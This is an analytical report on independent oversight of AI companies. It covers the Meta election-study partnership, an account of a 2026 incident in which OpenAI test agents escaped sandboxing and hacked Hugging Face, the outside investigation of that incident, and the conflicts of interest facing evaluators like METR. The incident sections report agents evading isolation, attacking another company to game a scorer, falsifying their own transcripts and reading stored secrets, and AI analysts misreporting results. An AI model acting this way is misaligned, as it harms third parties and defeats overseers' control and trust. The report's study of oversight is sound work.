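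Facebook (2020), now Meta, announced the study that August. Professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team and chose its 15 other academics. Together with Meta's researchers, they ran experiments on users who had agreed to take part. Some users stopped using the platforms for a while, and others saw posts in chronological order. In another experiment, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, the researchers removed political adverts from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for six weeks before the election.

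The academics set up several safeguards. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company themselves. They registered their research plans in advance and got approval from ethics boards. An outside academic was the lead author of every paper, and Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. The academics also had their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's team.

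The most unusual safeguard was the observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings, interviewed 41 people and read emails and drafts. He described the division of power in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

| | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and design | Had the final say on research design | Helped shape the questions and refused to test new features |
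| Data | Checked code and watched some analyses on a shared screen | Held the raw user data and ran the analyses |
| Order of the papers | Agreed it with Meta | Recommended which to finish first |
| Conclusions | Had the final say | Could offer advice |
| Publication | Led every paper | Could object on privacy or legal grounds |

Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had "independence by permission". He did not think other partnerships should copy the arrangement.

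One team wanted network data (who follows whom), which is important for understanding how posts spread, but Meta would not provide it. After the journal *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

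Meta also influenced which results the public saw first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments they expected to show the smallest effects. This made good scientific sense, because those experiments were the quickest to analyse and had a better chance of getting into a leading journal. But the order also suited Meta, because the first headlines were likely to suggest that Facebook did little harm to politics.

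The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Meta quoted Wagner's finding that changes to users' feeds did not reduce polarisation in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), and stressed the academics' "full operational and intellectual independence". Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, said the papers added to evidence that the platforms' main features alone do not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. The experiments lasted about three months, during an election, when people's views are especially hard to change. The safeguards protected the papers, but Meta could still exaggerate their findings.

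A University of Michigan archive then opened the data to other researchers, as announced in *Data from Facebook, Instagram study on 2020 presidential election released* (2023). They could use the data to check the published analyses, but not to find out what Meta had left out.

Academics would face the same problems if they studied a frontier developer's internal use of AI. They could not ask for a monitoring log if they didn't know it existed, and an employee might not mention it. It would help to agree on a written list of available records at the start, and to give company researchers who share information with outsiders legal protection, as Wagner suggests.

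The academics would also need to work faster. The first election papers took about three years, and an AI developer would have replaced its models several times in that period. A contract could limit how long the company has to raise privacy or security objections.

Many researchers could not negotiate terms like these. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) points out that academics often have less bargaining power and less access to lawyers than companies do, and calls for legal representation and codes of practice to help them. Wagner had a similar concern about the safeguards in the Facebook study, because researchers in many countries could not afford to refuse payment and hire their own assistants and publicists.

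### Who pays the researchers?

A large majority of computer science faculty have at some point received money from Big Tech or worked for it, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). This measure is broad, since it counts a single past award as well as a current job. The paper also cites an AI policy article in which five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies that future AI rules might affect.

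The best evidence of how such ties affect a field comes from social media research. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), half of the research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, but most of those papers didn't mention them. Undisclosed ties were also common among reviewers and editors. Research with industry ties was less likely to focus on the effects of a platform's large-scale features.

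This last finding doesn't show that anyone falsified a result. Companies may fund people who were already interested in other subjects, and a person can have a conflict of interest without acting on it, as *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) notes. But a company can influence oversight research without changing any study's conclusions if awkward questions, such as whether a developer follows its own safety rules, never get funded.

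*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that companies were funding more AI papers, and that these papers had a growing influence on other work but were more insular in what they cited. Some of that influence may be because companies choose to fund strong researchers.

Disclosure would be an easy first step. In July 2026, an open letter asked philosophy journals to make authors declare jobs, consultancies, grants and investments that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. The letter, reproduced in part by Leiter Reports (2026), also covers some non-financial interests. Daily Nous' *Time for Philosophy’s COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026) points out that medicine has gone further, with a public registry of gifts to doctors in the United States. A similar registry for AI researchers would let a regulator check an adviser's ties without relying on each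 journal's rules.

### The shortage of computers and people

Academics with no conflicts of interest may still lack the resources to study frontier models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. These figures don't measure computing power, but a university that cannot pay for large experiments cannot easily check the experiments a developer runs.

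Companies produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*, a South Korean newspaper report by 이. The report also covers a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. The share who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Those who left universities for companies then published 65% fewer papers a year than similar researchers who stayed, and obtained far more patents.

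Pay is part of the reason professors leave for industry. In 2021, the top 1% of industry researchers earned $1.94 million, while their counterparts at universities earned $392,000. When a professor leaves, the university loses someone who could have advised a regulator or trained evaluators. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the expertise to govern what the companies build.

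Academics can avoid some of these limits by studying models with published weights, which they can examine and retrain without asking the developer. But they still need enough computing power, and their results may not apply to a company's strongest internal models.

### Is it worth accepting a company's terms?

Defenders of partnerships argue that company money and access allow research that would otherwise be impossible. The Facebook study is good evidence for this. Wagner was sure that the academics could not have written some of their papers without Meta, and no outsider could have changed the feeds of thousands of users. Academics may also get expensive equipment, large private datasets and more influence on what a company does.

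The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) were similarly divided. Several doubted that industry research was rigorous or neutral, but they valued the companies' data and skilled staff, and broadly wanted more collaboration. One thought that companies doing risky research should adopt more academic standards. Another said that some AI safety researchers are prejudiced against traditional universities and think little good work comes from them.

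The defenders are right that refusing all company help would leave important questions unanswered. This justifies accepting limits that protect users' privacy or prevent attacks, but not hiding who paid for a study or letting a company block an unfavourable result. The Leiden Declaration calls for public laboratories that are financially independent of industry, which could give academics more computing power without company help. They would still need access to company records. The AI Act could give a few of them that access, because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. But those experts would have to keep confidential information secret, so they might be unable to publish their most important findings.

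## What happened when outsiders investigated a serious AI incident?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited in three outside researchers. In the summer of 2026, they read the confidential records of a model that OpenAI had never released and published their findings within a month.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it did not intend to release. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but many got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. KQED called the incident one of the first publicly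 disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own.

OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An alert about OpenAI's internal network on 19 July led its staff to discover the agents' role on 20 July, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

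### Two days that became six

METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, joined them under a contract with METR. (METR and Redwood's pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring that summer was a separate project.) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' working conditions in unusual detail.

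On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning step by step. OpenAI supplied about 200 more when they asked. Late on the last day, it also gave them the full contents of an improvised message board that the agents had used. In their first draft, on 1 August, the researchers warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how much was missing.

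The researchers then asked for a much broader set of records. OpenAI replied that collecting them would take too long, and preferred to proceed and have the report describe the gap. During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers measured the gap by tracing a random sample of messages back to the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could match only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then assembled about 1,200 transcripts, including some the researchers had already seen, and invited them back for 15 and 16 August.

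With the larger collection, the investigators could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. The best part of their method was testing one set of records against another instead of accepting OpenAI's word that the records were complete. The poor result in early August helped them get better data. But both sets came from OpenAI, so the check could not detect activity missing from both.

The public report would have been much weaker if OpenAI had not allowed more than the original two days. The researchers did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified small parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. They also discovered that they had mistaken the name of a leading agent for a phase of a project.

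### An investigation run largely by AI

The three researchers could not read all the material themselves because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR followed its usual policy on payment and accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI also turned off filters that had blocked the analysis of hacking material and raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

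The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third played down an agent's deception of Hugging Face. The analysts wrote more than a thousand pages in total, and the researchers had no time to read much of the output from several searches. The researchers spot-checked what they could but expected that errors remained. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

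These problems affect some findings more than others. The researchers counted messages with fairly simple text searches, so their count is probably sound. Their estimate of how many agents joined the attack, and their explanation of why, depend much more on an AI model's reading of the transcripts. But without AI, they could have read only a small fraction of the transcripts, and they are surely right that they could not have done a similar investigation in six days.

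### What the 91 pages added

The outsiders and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August. Forlini (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's 37-page report covers the period from the first warning signs in May to the clean-up after the attack. The outsiders' 91-page report concentrates on a single week and examines the agents' behaviour much more closely.

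The most useful finding by Wijk and colleagues is that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automatic scorer worked. OpenAI wrote that agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. But the researchers found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. According to their written reasoning, the agents expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI was not running the check that the agents were trying to beat.

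A company that believed its agents wanted the answers might try to prevent another attack by hiding the answers better, but that would have done little in this case.

The report also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, although agents recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. The researchers searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

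The two reports largely agree on what caused the incident. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the required way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. The outsiders partly filled this gap by reporting that OpenAI had told each agent to use only the specified flaw and had warned that any other approach would fail. That makes it hard to argue that the agents had simply misunderstood their task.

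OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outsiders' report, apart from the general terms of the work. The researchers gave the company a private version with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some context on how it had trained and used the research model, which is a real loss because training may explain why the model behaved as it did. The researchers state at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

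### The questions OpenAI ruled out

The strongest criticism of the investigation is that its scope was too narrow. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

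OpenAI's own report shows how much this left out. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

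Outsiders would want to know who saw each warning and why nobody stopped the tests. The three researchers could not find out because their seven questions were all about the agents, not the staff.

The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. They read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Next Web also highlighted OpenAI's admission that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working with OpenAI's outside lawyers.

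OpenAI also wrote that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The investigators had no mandate to test this claim, though they might well have wanted to, since the separate pilot that summer found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring.

In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal gave new evidence for the criticism that the investigation's scope was too narrow. He cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's (Blumenthal, 2026). The investigation centred on one message board and one week, so it was unlikely to find these posts. Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators any information. According to the investigators' own timeline, which partly answers his question, OpenAI turned down their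 request for broader data in early August and met most of a revised request two weeks later.

Blumenthal relayed another warning from safety researchers, citing a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. They feared that technical changes in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, could make this kind of investigation harder to repeat. Wijk and colleagues had relied on the agents' written reasoning for nearly all their conclusions about motive. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, investigators may be able to establish what it did but not why.

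The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". They arrived while OpenAI's own inquiry was still running, nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them at some length, and OpenAI twice invited them back when the data proved incomplete. They admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their decisions on drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

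They have a good case on timing. Questions from outsiders in the first weeks can shape which records a company collects, and here they clearly did. The precedent is less attractive on scope. By OpenAI's account, its dates ran from the first time a model gained administrator access to the service until the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. That period made sense for a study of the attack, but much less for a study of why OpenAI failed to prevent it, which was the subject the company had most reason to keep to itself.

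### Who told governments, and when

European politicians and officials gave different accounts of how they heard about the attack. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported. Senior European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before announcing them, according to Financial Express, citing Reuters.

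Both accounts may be true, since a member of parliament might not know about a private briefing to the Commission. But the Commission cannot have had much notice, because OpenAI made the connection only the day before its announcement.

OpenAI also probably didn't have to tell them anything. The Next Web points out that the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack.

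The Australian government waited much longer to learn of an incident. An OpenAI agent breached a government portal for Medicare data in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Slow detection may explain part of the delay, as it did with Hugging Face. Even so, the government could not check what was taken or fix the vulnerability until it knew about the breach.

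Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. After OpenAI's announcement, fifteen states told the company to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, The Next Web reported. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and its response, due by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. California went on to sue. A coalition of AI policy and safety groups wanted the federal government to lead instead, and asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*).

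These requests overlap but differ greatly in legal force. OpenAI can choose how much to say in reply to a senator's letter, whereas a subpoena creates a legal duty to respond. But a state attorney general's office is unlikely to have staff who can interpret a thousand transcripts of AI agents at work. METR and Redwood had staff who could do this, but they had no legal power.

### The comparison with air accidents

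Two legal scholars, Arnold and Llerena, want to combine the two. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, they wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, hire experts to examine the systems involved, and work with outside groups such as METR.

Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents and can issue subpoenas. An airline cannot limit the board's investigators to one week of its records or rule out questions about its maintenance staff. With similar powers, investigators at OpenAI could have started with the warnings in May and interviewed the people who let the tests continue. They could also have demanded all the transcripts on the first day, instead of getting them on the fifth.

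Everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, but OpenAI's agents had been getting out of their test environment since May without anyone outside knowing. An accident investigator for AI would therefore also need a law requiring developers to report escapes and near misses, including those involving models they never plan to sell. Otherwise, the investigator would examine only the incidents that a victim noticed or a company chose to announce.

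It would also have to choose which incidents to investigate. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and most would not justify weeks of work by a team of specialists.

METR proposed a way to sort AI incidents in July, shortly before its investigation at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The OpenAI investigation fell well short of that proposal.

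| | METR's proposal for a thorough investigation | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
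| Staff | Interviews | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Training | Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Fixes | A judgement on whether the developer's plans would address the causes | Outside the scope |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR had also suggested that narrower investigations could establish basic facts quickly, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. It was a good first investigation, but the fuller one should have followed, with access to the research model and its training data. OpenAI had a reasonable motive for locking that model away, since its agents had just attacked another company, but supervised access in a secure environment would have dealt with most of the danger.

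METR's proposal would not help with a developer that refused to agree to it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish the records of what their engineers asked and what the agents did. This would let anyone investigate, but the transcripts from July also contain working methods for breaking into computer systems. Giving them to a public investigator would be safer than publishing them in full.

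Congress has concentrated on other remedies. Days after OpenAI's announcement, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, with the Commerce Department accrediting the auditors. A separate Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Blumenthal argued that the incident showed the need for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he said would require independent audits. An auditor might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before July. A halt order might have stopped the tests after the first warnings, if anyone in government had known about those warnings. Neither power would by itself give investigators the right to enter after an incident and choose their own questions.

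## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it examines?

The researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack took no fee from the company. They still worried about deterring other developers and, according to The Indian Express, changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. A company can therefore influence an evaluator it doesn't pay. It may have chosen the evaluator, it decides whether to invite the evaluator back, and it may have employed the evaluator's staff or may hire them later.

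### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators. A company that wants a lenient report can pick an evaluator likely to write one, without pressuring anyone, and outsiders don't learn which candidates it turned down. Researchers raised this problem early. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) describes a proposal for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications to test models, partly so that companies would not choose their own testers.

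Payment gives a company a more obvious influence over an evaluator. Anthropic requires its evaluators not to depend on it financially, but it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of Accenture's work, according to Clubic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies also run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. The business group is probably the bigger problem, because Accenture is so large that it could easily do without an evaluation fee, but a harsh report might damage a partnership worth much more. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund this work, and thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay.

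METR avoids the problem by relying mainly on donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. On its *About* page, METR rules out money from frontier AI companies and donations from their employees.

METR accepts free use of the companies' models, though it could probably afford to pay for it. But it could not have bought OpenAI's confidential transcripts, so it still depends on the company for access even if it refuses payment.

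Donors may have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if a similar network of charities supported the groups that checked BP and Shell. A good test, from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

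David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence from Anthropic, because METR grew out of the same AI safety movement as many of the company's staff and supporters. Such ties could bias an evaluator in either direction, since a donor with shares in a developer gains from a favourable report, while a donor who fears AI may prefer an alarming one. Neither critic has pointed to a finding that a donor changed, and METR has enough donors that it could probably keep operating if it lost one. Still, readers could better judge its independence if they knew which donors held stakes in AI companies.

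### What METR left out of its pilot report

METR has been unusually frank about how its need for access affected the Frontier Risk Report. None of the four companies in it had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But a participant could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked what METR wrote about it in private could therefore have withdrawn, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did.

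The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR wrote that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. Any careful author would do the same. It is more worrying that METR also admitted to setting a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and trying not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Regulators, investors and rivals' safety teams would find those comparisons very useful. METR said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement, but it stood by its conclusions.

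A reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was true in early 2026, when no company had to take part. The White House accord has since given its signatories a reason to have an outside evaluator, but each can still replace one that criticizes it.

METR has also published criticism of Anthropic, finding in May 2026 that the company's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still let METR staff in for the eleven-week assessment three months later, which is encouraging. But METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Telling the company that a model was too dangerous to use would be a harder test of the relationship.

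### Where the staff come from, and where they go

Evaluators need people who understand how developers build frontier models, and many of those people have worked for a developer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR also employs former Anthropic staff. Former insiders know which records to ask for and which explanations to doubt, but they may also have friends at the company or hope to work there again.

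The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 to deal with such conflicts. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early users. On the AEF-1 checklist, evaluators state whether anyone working on an evaluation currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that a person who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

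Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in job talks with the company, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. He cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told its readers. But disclosure is a weak remedy, because an evaluator who hopes for a job offer has a strong personal reason to please the company, and should leave the team until the talks are over. Bak-Coleman also found that a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

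Banning former employees would go too far, because evaluators would lose much of their expertise. American heart specialists have a more practical rule for their guideline-writing panels, which lets a member with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion but not vote on recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how the company's monitoring works and leave colleagues to judge its quality.

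An evaluator's ties to a competitor can be a problem too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but OpenAI could still use the investment to cast doubt on a critical finding, even if the finding is correct.

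### A trial with polluting factories

The best evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help.

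The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system for two years. They also randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

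Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory had not chosen or paid them, so differences in honesty or skill between firms cannot explain the result. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

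The old system in Gujarat closely resembles the White House accord, under which each company finds its own auditor. The trial is therefore a strong warning about commercial auditors whom developers choose and pay. It is less relevant to METR, which takes no fee and does not compete for clients on price. Since the researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, the trial cannot show how much changing only one of these would help.

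Repeat checks would be harder for AI than for chimney smoke, which an engineer can measure again and compare with a legal limit. Another evaluator could rerun a test of whether a model can find software flaws, but two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. Checks would work best on the records behind such a judgement. For example, a second team could confirm that the first reported every test it ran and described the transcripts accurately.

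The factories also had a reason to act on bad results, because the regulator could shut them down. If an auditor found a serious problem at an American AI developer today, the accord would give no public body the power to shut the developer down. Honest reports might still embarrass the company or give a state attorney general evidence for a lawsuit, but the factory trial gives no reason to expect the same improvement without a regulator.

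### Boeing's delegated inspectors

Sanger's remark that Boeing cannot certify its own planes is true in law, but Boeing employees do much of the certification work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of them to check designs on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed these employees itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House transportation committee investigated and reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay that could be catastrophic in flight. Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew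 about the result and did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees in this role had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA had the authority to refuse the aircraft, but it lacked information that people working on its behalf had. Like internal reviewers at AI developers, those people worked for the company they were examining, which decided their pay and promotion. METR is in a better position because it has its own money and can publish its conclusions. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, so employment by a regulator does not guarantee independence either.

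In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each new employee whom a manufacturer selects to do certification work on the agency's behalf. An equivalent rule for AI would let a public body approve the members of an evaluation team. At present, OpenAI can often approve or reject the people who assess it.

### How good is the comparison with bank examiners?

Anthropic admits that its comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, and the differences are large.

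| | Resident bank examiners in the United States | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Anthropic's consent |
| Who selects them | The regulator | Anthropic chooses METR |
| Who pays | The regulator, which may charge banks a fee | METR's donors, though the AI companies provide free use of models |
| Taking a job at the company | Senior examiners must generally wait a year | METR reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest |
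| Power to order changes | Yes, through the regulator | None |
| Publication | Examination reports are confidential | METR publishes its findings, with limited redactions |

Fees from banks do less harm than Anthropic's payments to Accenture, because a bank cannot use its fee to choose a different examiner and an examiner's next posting does not depend on the bank's goodwill.

METR's clear advantage over bank examiners is that it publishes its findings. The public usually cannot read what bank examiners find, so it cannot tell when they are too lenient. They were too lenient with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 with 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review the following month found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them. Even inspectors with legal access and good information can achieve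 little if their superiors hesitate.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate, while METR has six people at Anthropic. Krell's firm sells AI security services, so he isn't neutral, but he is right about rotation. People who share an office for years tend to become friends, and a regulator with many examiners can move them before friendship affects their work. To rotate its few specialists, METR would have to send them to another developer, which would worry Anthropic for commercial reasons.

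### Terms for the companies to accept

Contract terms are the easiest remedies to adopt because they don't require legislation. METR proposed such terms in October, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Mother Jones adds that METR ideally wants access to code, including training code, and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

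These terms make a company's account easier to check. Once they are published, readers can also see when a company has offered less than an evaluator asked for, as OpenAI did in November. But METR can only respond by refusing the work. The company could then hire a less demanding evaluator, and the public would learn even less.

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that a developer make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of them are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert the company and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Claims like these are much better than a general assurance that a model is safe, because evaluators can prove them wrong. But a developer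 could avoid an awkward subject by making no claim about it, so evaluators need the right to add claims of their own.

The open letter that more than 200 researchers had signed by October asks for more. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company and have full editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
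2. Each company brings in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
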